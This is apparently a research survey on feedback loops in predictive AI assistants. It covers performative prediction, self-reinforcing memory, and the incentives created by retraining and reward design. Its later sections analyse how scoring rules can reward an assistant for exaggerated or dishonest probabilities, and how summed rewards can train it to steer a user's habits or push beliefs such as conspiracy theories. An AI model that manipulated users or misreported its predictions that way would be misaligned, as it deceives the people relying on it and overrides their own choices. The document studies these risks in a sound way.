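Counting accepted suggestions can also overstate their influence. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of programmers using Amazon's coding assistant, found that people accepted suggestions they didn't particularly need because the code resembled what they already meant to write. One participant accepted a complete sentence, deleted more than half of it and finished it differently. A log would record that as an accepted suggestion, though the suggestion may have saved only some typing.

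### Evidence from products in use

Products in daily use provide larger samples, but few published tests include people who get no suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (November 2026) describes randomised tests among people using Copilot's code suggestions. As in the live tests at Twitter, Kwai and Spotify, the comparison group normally used the existing version, so the results don't show how people would have edited code without suggestions.

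One of the tests does show how much users' reactions can depend on presentation. The developers left the model unchanged but stopped Copilot from showing suggestions again after users had ignored them, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. Training a model to avoid dismissals would have counted the extra ones against its predictions, even though a display rule caused them.

Evidence is more limited for assistants that offer help unasked. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study of one such assistant for programmers, measured the assistant's effects only through participants' own reports.

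Netflix has estimated how much of the viewing that follows a recommendation the recommendation caused. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, compared a user who gets a recommendation for a title with an average user who doesn't. They divided the difference in the chance of watching into three parts:

- 51.3% came from the first user's existing interest in the title.
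- 6.8% was the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user.
- 41.9% was the additional effect of recommending it to someone the system had picked out.

About half the difference would therefore exist without the recommendation. The recommendation causes the other half, mostly among people who were already likely to watch. If suggestions to Ana work the same way, they will change her behaviour most when the assistant's confidence in its prediction is already high.

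These figures come from a statistical model of viewing by two million users. The researchers checked it against a five-week experiment in which they changed how often certain categories appeared, with about a million users in each group. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured shifts. But the model's estimate of the third part depends on the assumption that a recommendation increases a given title's appeal equally for everyone.

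The influence of suggestions may have built up over time at Pinterest, where people save images to collections. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that uses a person's latest 100 actions to predict whether they will click, save or hide an image. In a test with 1.5% of users in each group, the new model increased saves by 11%. The improvement was larger when Pinterest gave the model to everyone. Xia and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which a more responsive feed led people to engage more, and retraining on that engagement improved the feed further.

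They don't report the size of the extra gain, and it has other possible explanations. Presumably no users stayed on the old model after the full release, so the gain could partly reflect a change in season or in another part of the site. The training data would also have changed. During the test, most users were still reacting to images the old model had chosen. After the release, the new model could learn from reactions to its own choices, which might improve its ranking even if nobody's habits had changed.

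*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* reports a trial of phone notifications for people with high blood pressure. At each of 187,517 moments, the trial randomly decided whether to send a person a notification, and about half of the notifications encouraged physical activity. People took almost the same number of steps in the hour after an activity notification as they did otherwise, with an estimated ratio of 1.01 and a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.04. Most people had nearly 700 of these moments, about four a day for roughly six months. Since the trial measures an average, it can't rule out that the notifications encouraged some people and put off others, but they didn't make people much more active overall.

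### Which results apply to an assistant like Ana's

The study closest to Ana's situation, *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026), tested a browser extension that predicts a person's next step in a search, such as opening a result or rewriting the query. A small language model turns the prediction into a written suggestion. A policy gradient update then makes the extension more likely to predict that action if the person accepts the suggestion, and less likely if they discard it.

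Eighteen people used the extension for three weeks, with suggestions switched off for the first week. After the suggestions began, the average query grew from 3.5 to 4.1 words, and the average session shrank from 6.8 to 5.2 queries. People accepted 36.4% of suggestions. Nobody spent all three weeks without suggestions, so some of the change may have come from different tasks or from growing used to the extension. Still, the change is consistent with the caption experiment, in which the assistant's presence changed the behaviour it was predicting.

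The personalised model predicted the next action correctly 38.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the best generic model. Zerhoudi and Granitzer take this as confirmation that it had learned each person's search habits. But they tested it on actions from the weeks when suggestions were on, and users may have taken some of those actions because the model suggested them. They could have checked for this by testing the adapted model on records from the first week, when its predictions could not have influenced anyone.

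Arnold and colleagues' main result probably applies to next-action assistants too. A document that is already open makes the predicted choice the easiest one, just as a word that needs only one tap does. The effect should be strongest on days when Ana hasn't decided what to do, because complier meetings can be most common then. The 6-point rise in predictability is specific to captions and that keyboard, so it can't be used to estimate how often an open document would change her plans.

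The opinion experiments are relevant mainly because they show that rejected suggestions can have an effect. Their half-point shift came from assistants that argued for one side of a public debate, whereas suggesting that someone open a notes document involves no argument. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) may be a closer guide to how strongly advice affects a choice. In that study, 400 employees in South Korea divided an imaginary pension among 11 products, then were randomly given either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to their final choices. Like the people judging faces, these employees had already made a first choice, and someone who has not yet chosen may be easier to sway.

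Netflix recommendations can introduce viewers to titles they didn't know about. Ana already knows she has notes to write and email to answer, so her assistant can mostly just remind her or save her effort. The notification trial suggests that reminders alone may do little when the action takes effort. An assistant that opens the document and fills in the attendees also does part of the task for her.

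None of these experiments tested an assistant that carries out the whole predicted action. If Ana's assistant predicts that she will answer an email and then sends the answer itself, the email gets answered whether or not she would have answered it. Unless the developer excludes such cases, every prediction the assistant acts on will count as correct.

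## How does a prediction come to confirm itself?

When Ana writes her notes only because the assistant opened the document, the log records one misleading success. A self-confirming feedback loop begins when a developer trains the next version of the model on that log. The new version predicts notes more confidently, opens the document more often and so produces more successes of the same kind. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) likewise say in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a decision which changes an outcome closes a loop only if someone uses the outcome again, for instance to retrain the model.

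Their classification covers automated decisions such as lending and hiring, and sorts loops by the part of the system that the decision affects. A predictive assistant has four main routes:

- Following: Ana does what the assistant predicted because it predicted it.
- Selective feedback: only the options that the assistant suggests ever receive a reaction.
- Memory: the assistant stores its own guesses about Ana and later uses them as evidence.
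- Execution: the assistant performs the predicted action, and the record of Ana's behaviour includes it.

Following requires Ana to change what she does, as people did in the keyboard and writing experiments. The other routes change the data or the user model, so they can operate even if she behaves exactly as she would have alone.

### Feedback only on what the assistant suggested

Pagan and colleagues show how decisions can control which data a model later learns from. In one of their examples, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In another, a police force that records crime only where it patrols learns nothing about crime in other neighbourhoods.

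Assistants that learn from acceptances have the same problem. Suppose Ana would accept 60% of offers to open her inbox and 50% of offers to open her notes. The assistant tries each offer three times, then always makes the one with the higher acceptance rate so far. There is a 6.4% chance (0.4³) that she turns down all three inbox offers. If she does, and has accepted at least one notes offer, the assistant will never offer the inbox again, because the inbox rate stays at zero and the notes rate stays above it. Its estimate for notes will settle at the correct 50%, and nobody will be able to detect the mistake about the inbox from the log.

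*The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021) describes a more complete case of a prediction confirming itself. A film service wrongly infers that a viewer likes only science fiction and shows her nothing else. Whatever she watches next is science fiction, so her history comes to support the inference.

Selective feedback can also change whose behaviour a developer sees. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. If those users give up on it, the new training data come from native speakers, and the next version may serve non-native speakers even worse. Similarly, if people who dislike an assistant's suggestions switch it off, the suggestions will look better because the data come only from the remaining users.

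LongNAP avoids this route because NAPsack captions everything on the screen, whether or not the model predicted it. Cursor Tab and Coco don't, so they have trouble learning about suggestions they have stopped making.

### A memory of the assistant's own guesses

LongNAP's design makes a memory loop possible, though nobody has reported one, and its published tests used recordings from 2021. Each entry in its memory pairs a stretch of activity with the model's reasoning about it, which often goes beyond what was on the screen. In an example from Shaikh and colleagues, a search returns an earlier inference that a researcher procrastinates heavily on writing papers. The judge scores only the predicted actions, so it never checks such claims. Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning is accurate.

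Suppose one of four attempts predicts that Ana will go to her email because she dislikes writing. She does go to her email, but only because a client has sent something urgent. The attempt scores best, so the system saves its reasoning. After the next meeting, a search returns that entry, the new attempts build on it, and the system saves the reasoning from the best one too. A few weeks later, the memory may hold a dozen entries describing Ana as someone who dislikes writing, all derived from one guess. If a search returned five of them, they would look like five separate pieces of evidence.

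If the predictions stay hidden, Ana's behaviour limits the damage, because reasoning that leads to poor predictions should lose to reasoning that leads to better ones. But the system saves the best of four attempts even when all four are poor. If all four retrieved the same mistaken entry, comparing them may not expose the mistake. The search favours recent entries, which helps an old guess fade, but every new copy of the guess counts as recent. PowerNAP never empties its memory, so these copies could keep accumulating.

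Other agents give some evidence of what happens when a system reuses its own outputs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents that solve each new task by looking up similar ones they have attempted before. One answers questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent copied its earlier output, including any errors. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under four rules for adding to its memory.

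| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. Storing only what a language model approved helped the hospital agent a great deal, but the driving agent still did worse than it had with its starting memory. LongNAP's filter resembles the strict check, since its judge compares predictions with what the user did. That comparison is sound only if the assistant hasn't influenced what the user did.

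Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that also turn their records into general rules. They describe a cycle called error reproduction, in which a faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the agent records what it did, and it later derives the same faulty rule from that record. They compared several kinds of memory on three sets of simulated tasks, using three language models. Averaged over the nine combinations, agents that kept only records succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks, while agents that kept both records and rules succeeded on 49.3%. The most successful agents, at 59.9%, kept the records, worked out guidance for each task when needed and then discarded it.

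Wang and colleagues also found links between earlier rules and later ones. These links are consistent with the cycle but don't prove it, and stored rules could do harm for other reasons, such as a good rule being applied to the wrong task. If their account is right, though, a note that someone deletes from an editable user model may come back. Suppose Ana deletes a stored note that she always writes things up after client meetings. The assistant's history still includes every time it opened the document after a meeting because of that note, and it could derive the note again from that history.

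All of these agents were solving tasks that have right answers. Work on guesses about a person has so far been mostly theoretical. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes how a chatbot's inferences about its user stay in the conversation and become premises for its next inferences, but it offers a conceptual framework without an experiment.

### When the assistant does what it predicted

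If SleepWalk's agent carried out predictions while powerNAP was learning, the predictions could confirm themselves without Ana doing anything. LongNAP's data doesn't identify who performed an action, so unless a developer added that information, NAPsack could caption the agent's clicks as Ana's. The model would predict "opens notes document", the agent would open it, and the judge would find a match even if Ana had left her desk. This too is a possibility in the design, and no one has reported it happening.

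A developer could label the agent's actions and leave them out of training, which would remove the false matches. But Ana's next action would still start from the screen the agent left. If she closes a document that the agent opened, the record will include an action she would not have taken without the agent.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Following has been studied the longest and with the most mathematics. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace this work to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. The same distinction applies to the predictions an assistant keeps hidden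 and those it shows to users.

Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found that a public prediction can come true even if it affects the outcome. A square graph can illustrate this, with the published prediction along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. If the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction, the graph is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. That line must meet the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where the prediction equals the outcome. For Ana, this means that at least one probability would be correct if the assistant showed it, though it may differ from the probability that she would write her notes unassisted.

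Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. They replace this with *D*(θ), the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights θ. If ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's error on an example *Z*, retraining means choosing

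θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) when *Z* comes from *D*(θₜ).

The developer collects data while one version of the model is in use and fits the next version to those data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it this way produces the same model. It is then the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so the developer has no reason to change it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while such a model is in use never give the developer a reason to change it, even though another model might predict better if deployed. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error once its effect on the data is included, and show that a stable model needn't be optimal. Retraining is a search only for stability, because each round fits a model to the latest data without accounting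 for how that model will change the data.

They also prove that retraining will reach a stable model under three conditions. A small change in the model must cause a sufficiently small change in the data, and the error function must be smooth and strongly curved, so that the best fit is unique and shifts only slightly when the data does. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

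### Retraining on Ana's notes

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a case simple enough to work by hand. If the assistant shows a prediction *f*, the average behaviour that follows is

behaviour = *s* + β*f*.

Here *s*, which Hardt calls the stable signal, is the part of the behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction. The feedback strength β is how much the behaviour rises per unit increase in the prediction. For Ana, *s* is the probability that she writes her notes unassisted, assuming a prediction of zero has the same effect as no prediction.

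If training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average of what people did. Each round of retraining therefore gives

*f*ₜ₊₁ = *s* + β*f*ₜ.

At a stable point the prediction stops changing, so *f* = *s* + β*f*, and

*f* = *s* / (1 − β).

Each round multiplies the predictions' distance from this point by β. If β is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks towards zero wherever the predictions started.

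Suppose Ana writes notes after 30% of meetings unassisted, and β is 0.4. The assistant might have this effect if it did more when more confident, from typing a title to drafting the first paragraph. A developer first trains the model while hiding its predictions from Ana, so it correctly predicts 0.30, and then starts showing her the predictions.

| Version | Prediction | Ana's rate while that version is in use | Error on assisted behaviour | Error on unassisted behaviour |
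|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.420 | 12 points too low | None |
| Second | 0.420 | 0.468 | 4.8 points too low | 12 points too high |
| Third | 0.468 | 0.487 | 1.9 points too low | 16.8 points too high |
| Fourth | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.8 points too low | 18.7 points too high |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | None | 20 points too high |

With each version, the model's error on assisted behaviour falls and its error on unassisted behaviour grows. The developer can measure only the first from a log of assisted meetings, and the only version that predicted Ana's unassisted rate correctly had the largest measured error. In the limit, the model is perfectly calibrated on that log, because it predicts notes with a probability of 50% and Ana writes them half the time, but it overstates her unassisted rate by 20 percentage points.

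The loop doesn't make every prediction come true. If the first version had predicted 0.90, Ana's rate would have been 0.66, and the next versions would have predicted 0.66, 0.56 and 0.53 on the way down to 0.50. Retraining corrects the exaggerated prediction here, but the predictions still settle on the wrong value.

The error matters more when β differs between actions. Suppose clearing email is a separate yes/no event, so Ana can do both tasks after a meeting, or neither. Without assistance, she clears her email after 40% of meetings. β for this action is only 0.1 because bringing an inbox to the front saves little work.

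| Action | Unassisted rate | β | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | 30% | 0.4 | 0.30 / 0.6 = 50% |
| Clearing email | 40% | 0.1 | 0.40 / 0.9 = 44% |

Without help, Ana is more likely to clear her email. After two rounds of retraining, the model ranks notes first, at 46.8% to email's 44.4%, and it never changes back. An assistant that could prepare only one task would then prepare her notes. That might be useful to her, but a developer who read the ranking as a description of what she does without help would wrongly conclude that she favors notes over email.

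The same formula shows how severe the execution route can be. Suppose the assistant writes the notes itself after a randomly chosen share *f* of meetings, and Ana writes them after 30% of the rest. If the record doesn't identify who wrote them, the recorded rate is

*f* + 0.30(1 − *f*) = 0.30 + 0.70*f*.

So β is 0.70, and the stable prediction is 0.30 / 0.30, or 100%. The predictions start at 0.30 and rise to 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 as they move toward 100%, although Ana herself never writes notes more often than before.

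The result depends on how the assistant decides when to act. Suppose it instead takes over a fixed half of Ana's meetings, writes notes after a share *f* of those, and does her email after the rest. The recorded rate is then 0.15 + 0.5*f*, which settles at 0.15 / 0.5, or the correct 30%. Hardt proves a general version of this for language models trained on a mixture of human text and their own output. If each round includes a fixed share of fresh human text, the model moves steadily towards the human distribution. The meetings Ana still handles herself correspond to the fresh text. Nothing brings the first assistant's recorded rate back to 30% in this way, because it adds notes whenever it predicts them and never removes any.

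### Can the loop run to extremes?

In the linear formula, the probability that Ana writes a note can't exceed 1 even when the prediction is 1, so *s* + β can't exceed 1. As long as she sometimes writes notes unassisted, a positive β must stay below 1 and the predictions must settle. In this model, she would also return to 30% as soon as the assistant was switched off.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, reach a darker conclusion because they assume that the person changes. A number μ represents a user's interest in an item, and it carries over from one recommendation to the next. They call the interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In their simplest model,

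μₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μₜ + *b*,

where *k* and *b* describe how being shown the item changes the user's interest. This has the same form as Hardt's equation, with 1 + *k* in place of β. Interest stays within limits if *k* is between −2 and 0 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 0, unless it starts exactly at its equilibrium. The equations differ in what they describe: in Hardt's, the assistant's prediction carries over from round to round, and in this one the user's interest does.

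Even a small carry-over could push Ana to an extreme. Suppose that each month, one tenth of the assistant's effect becomes habit. In the first month, the assistant raises her note-writing from 30% to 50%, so her unassisted rate rises by 2 points to 32%. If β stays at 0.4 and retraining keeps the model up to date, her unassisted rate then grows by about 6.7% of its current value each month. Within 11 months it reaches 60%, at which point the stable prediction is 100%. The one-tenth figure is invented, and only data could show whether an assistant's suggestions turn into lasting habits.

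Jiang and colleagues also prove a result for when a user's interest changes with some randomness. Suppose the system keeps showing an item, and there is some level above which the user's interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. The interest will then eventually pass any limit, though it may come back. If it also steadily tends to move further away once it is far from that level, it will go to one extreme and stay there.

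In one simulation, a recommender showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. For an item whose appeal grows with use, a click raises the user's interest slightly and a refusal lowers it by the same amount. Once the chance of a click is above one half, clicks tend to outnumber refusals, so the interest grows and further clicks become more likely. With every recommender except one that chose at random, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five.

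A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove them to extremes sooner than two that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little random noise to its choices sped up the process further, because it then sometimes recommended items whose appeal grew even more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process. Even random recommendations eventually led to extremes, though much more slowly.

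The best remedy Jiang and colleagues found was to keep exploring while adding new items at a steady rate, so the system doesn't have to show any one item indefinitely. A film service can keep adding films, but Ana has only a few things to do after a meeting. Jiang and colleagues also used simulated users, with reinforcement built in. They note that real interests are hard to measure because nobody observes them directly. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if people worked this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

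Hardt's more optimistic result is about strong feedback on a fixed underlying signal. For example, a platform might predict how many minutes people will watch a video and display videos with high predictions more prominently. Watch time isn't capped at 1, so β can exceed 1. If two videos have stable signals of 4 and 2 minutes and β is 1.5, the first video's predictions start at 4, rise to 10, then 19, and keep growing.

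Regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, can stop this. With a penalty of size δ, each round of retraining becomes

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (*s* + β*f*ₜ) / (1 + δ),

which settles at *s* / (1 + δ − β) if the size of β is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 3, the two videos settle at 1.6 and 0.8 minutes. Both figures are far too low, but the first is still twice the second, just as it is in the stable signals. Hardt concludes that the ranking of alternatives can survive feedback of any positive strength, while the absolute numbers don't.

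A developer who cares only about the ranking can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on how the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Retraining with rescaling still ends up ranking items by quality, unless the initial predictions are the exact opposite of the true signal. A measure of the angle between the predictions and that signal falls by at least 10% a round, so it shrinks to a tenth of its starting value within about 22 rounds.

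This guarantee requires β to be the same for every item, or at least not to favour some items in a way that distorts the signal. If β varies freely, each item settles at its own *s* / (1 + δ − β), and the ranking can change. Ana's notes and email are an example with no penalty. A large enough penalty would restore their order, but the developer would need to know both values of β to calculate it.

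Equal feedback seems unlikely for an assistant that prepares tasks, because some tasks are much easier to prepare than others. Hardt's result is therefore more reassuring when displaying a prediction has the same effect on every option than when the choice is between opening an inbox and drafting a document.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Some predictions make themselves less likely to come true. If a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and congest it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two medical examples. A hospital that predicts a patient's return may arrange extra care that prevents it. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death.

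The same assistant can produce both kinds of loop. Suppose it predicts the probability that Ana will skip her notes and reminds her more insistently when that probability is high. Without help, she skips them after 70% of meetings, and β is −0.4. The first prediction of 0.70 leads to a rate of 0.42, so the next version predicts 0.42 and reminds her less, and the rate rises to 0.53. Later predictions alternate above and below 0.50, moving closer each time until they settle there. The first version correctly predicted her unassisted behaviour and helped her most, but its prediction looked 28 points too high compared with the observed rate of 0.42.

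Ontañón and Zhu describe a less deliberate version, which they call the moving target problem. A service may correctly learn that a viewer likes science fiction when she has a wide choice. It then fills her screen with science fiction, and she starts to want documentaries.

Retraining may never settle if the assistant acts only when a prediction is above a threshold. Suppose it reminds Ana to write her notes whenever the predicted chance that she will skip them is above one half. She always writes them when reminded and always skips them otherwise. A model that predicts skipping triggers the reminder, so she writes her notes. The next model, trained on that result, predicts that she won't skip, so the assistant sends no reminder and she skips. If each model is fitted only to the latest round, the predicted chance alternates between 1 and 0 forever, because no prediction matches the behavior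 it leads to.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use the same mathematical example to introduce a way around the problem. They consider no-regret algorithms, which update after each observation and whose average error approaches or beats that of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard methods qualify, including gradient descent under suitable conditions. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer saves every version such an algorithm produces and chooses one at random for each use, the mixture becomes performatively stable, with a gap from perfect stability of at most the total regret divided by the number of rounds.

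The proof makes no assumption about how people respond to predictions, so it covers strong feedback and responses that change abruptly at a threshold. In Ana's case, retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest round soon produces predictions that stay at or just above one half. Farina and Perdomo also extend the result to cases where the data depend on every model used so far, such as when habits build up over time.

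They present this as a reason why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That is true in the sense that the developer eventually has no reason to replace the mixture with any single fixed model. But the extremes that Jiang and colleagues describe are still possible, because a model that always predicts notes for someone who now always writes them is also stable. A stable model can also be wrong about unassisted behaviour. The model that predicts 50% for Ana's notes is stable, but its prediction is 20 percentage points above her unassisted rate.

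## Can training reward an assistant for making its user more predictable?

Ana's assistant can come to overestimate how often she writes notes unassisted even if no step of the training favours models that influence her. A further worry is that training might favour such models, because a person with regular habits is easier to predict. Whether it favours them depends on what the training procedure compares.

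| Kind of training | What it compares | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | How well different weights fit data already collected | The best description of how Ana behaved under the last version |
| Reward for a single shown prediction | What Ana does just after each suggestion | The action she is most likely to take once the assistant suggests it |
| Reward summed over time | Total matches over days or weeks | A change in her habits, if that makes later matches easier |

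### Plain retraining

When a developer refits the model to last month's log, training scores every candidate set of weights against the same record of what Ana did, so a candidate that would make her more predictable next month scores no higher for it.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a machine built only to predict accurately, whose predictions begin to change the world, so that if it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. John_Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), argued that an ordinary learning algorithm wouldn't favor self-fulfilling predictions. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to fit a dataset, doesn't account for how the model's predictions will alter future datasets. Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that this holds only if the data are fixed in advance. If the developer lets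 the machine predict, waits for the outcome and rewards it for being right, training will select predictions that make themselves true. John_Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which was not the design he had in mind, and each argument seems to be right for the kind of training it describes.

Plain retraining can still drift towards a self-fulfilling prediction. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy gave an example with two outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine is designed as if its predictions had no effect, so it learns how often A occurs and predicts A that often. If a developer refits it to each new round of data, the frequency of A falls by 1% a round. It halves in about 69 rounds and approaches zero, where the machine always predicts B and is always right.

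Demski described a similar drift in a person who often does what the machine predicts. The machine comes to predict the patterns that work best as suggestions, and the person becomes more regular, though nobody intended this. So if Ana becomes easier to predict after installing an assistant, that alone doesn't show that the assistant's training rewarded the change.

When several predictions would each come true if shown, the one that plain retraining reaches can depend on where it starts, because retraining doesn't search for the one that scores best. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Under the paper's formula for this reaction,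 retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above 60%.

### Reward for a single shown prediction

With a policy gradient, the reward for a shown prediction includes whatever effect the prediction had on the user.

Suppose that without help Ana clears her email after 45% of meetings and writes notes after 35%. If the assistant brings her inbox to the front, the email figure rises to 50%, and if it opens a filled-in document, the notes figure rises to 55%. When the assistant keeps its predictions hidden, "email" earns the most reward because it matches what she does 45% of the time. When it shows them, "notes" matches 55% of the time and "email" 50%, so training moves the assistant towards predicting notes. The assistant only has to learn which suggestion Ana is most likely to follow, without planning anything or representing her reaction to it.

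The problem also affects assistants that output probabilities. Developers often score these probabilities with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest probability. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Honesty is guaranteed to earn the best expected score only if the prediction doesn't influence the event.

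Suppose instead that Ana's rate follows the linear formula used for retraining, *s* + β*f*. The expected penalty for showing the prediction *f* is then

(*s* + β*f*)(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *s* − β*f*)*f*².

A prediction is honest if it equals the rate it produces. The table compares the honest prediction with the one that has the lowest expected penalty, for three kinds of meeting with β = 0.4.

| Unassisted rate | Honest prediction | Its penalty | Best-scoring prediction | Rate it produces | Its penalty |
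|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.222 | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 40% | 67% | 0.222 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

In the last row, the assistant does best by showing 100%, although Ana will write notes only 80% of the time. Exaggerating makes the prediction less accurate, but it also makes her behaviour more regular, and regular behaviour carries a smaller penalty. In the first row, the assistant does best by showing 0%, which avoids encouraging her. The result in the middle row is a coincidence, because at exactly 50% a small push in either direction gains the assistant nothing.

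Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring prediction is almost never honest. The 20-point error in the table is the largest possible for a yes/no prediction with this β under the Brier score. The researchers also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring and true probabilities, large enough to mislead someone relying on the forecast.

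The bank example shows how harmful the incentive could be. If readers react according to the same formula, the AI would get its best Brier score by announcing a bank run with 100% certainty. The run would then happen 94.6% of the time, even though the AI could have given an honest forecast of 10%.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules can make the error arbitrarily small for yes/no predictions, but only if accuracy matters enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this, and an assistant usually chooses among far more than three actions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model of yes/no predictions with audits.

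Another approach is to ask for conditional predictions. Ana's assistant could predict how likely she is to write notes if the document opens, and how likely if it doesn't. If the prediction affects her only through whether the document opens, neither true probability depends on what the assistant predicts. But Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that ordinary proper scoring rules still don't guarantee honest predictions.

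For example, suppose the true probabilities are 50% with the document and 30% without it, and the computer opens the document only if the assistant predicts that this will help. If the assistant reports these probabilities honestly, the computer opens the document and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the assistant falsely predicts 20% with the document, the document stays closed, nobody finds out that the 20% was wrong, and the expected penalty falls to 0.21. Boeken and colleagues describe two ways to restore the incentive to be honest, one of which makes the forecaster's score depend partly on how well things turn out for the person deciding.

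These incentives matter only if the training procedure can respond to them. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that retraining doesn't, because each round treats the latest outcomes as given. With the same Brier score, retraining can therefore produce an accurate prediction of 67%, while a method that tries out predictions and reinforces the ones that score best can produce an exaggerated prediction of 100%.

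### Reward summed over time

A single-step reward never favours a suggestion that does worse today in order to do better next month. A summed reward can.

Suppose Ana's routine varies a lot, and an assistant that adapts to her each day matches what she does on 40% of days. Another assistant suggests notes every day, whatever she seems likely to do. Its suggestion matches what she does on only 30% of the first ten days, but by then she has formed a habit, and it matches on 70% of the days that follow.

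| Length of the reward period | Matches from adapting | Matches from steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 13 days | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 14 days | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 30 days | 12.0 | 17.0 |

Steering breaks even during day 14. A developer who adds up reward over 10 days would train the assistant to adapt, and one who adds it up over 30 days would train it to steer, with the same definition of a match. If the developer discounts by γ a day instead of stopping at a fixed date, steering pays when

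0.3γ¹⁰ > 0.1(1 − γ¹⁰),

which means a γ above about 0.87.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for rewards based on what people want. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function. They let the function depend on the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI system can change. To decide whether the system has influenced someone, they compare how the person changes with how that person would have changed if the system had done nothing. This applies the comparison with unassisted behaviour to preferences.

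In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 because Bob doesn't want it, but it also makes him a believer, so each later exposure gives +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so influencing Bob produces a net gain from the third step. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions, each judged by his state of mind at the time, will make him a believer and keep him that way.

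They also prove a general result for a simple family of cases in which one irreversible step changes the person. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough period the optimal policy is to change the person. The result applies to Ana's example if her new habit is permanent, since 70% is more than 40%. If the habit faded whenever the assistant stopped pushing, the reward lost by maintaining it would have to be subtracted from the gain.

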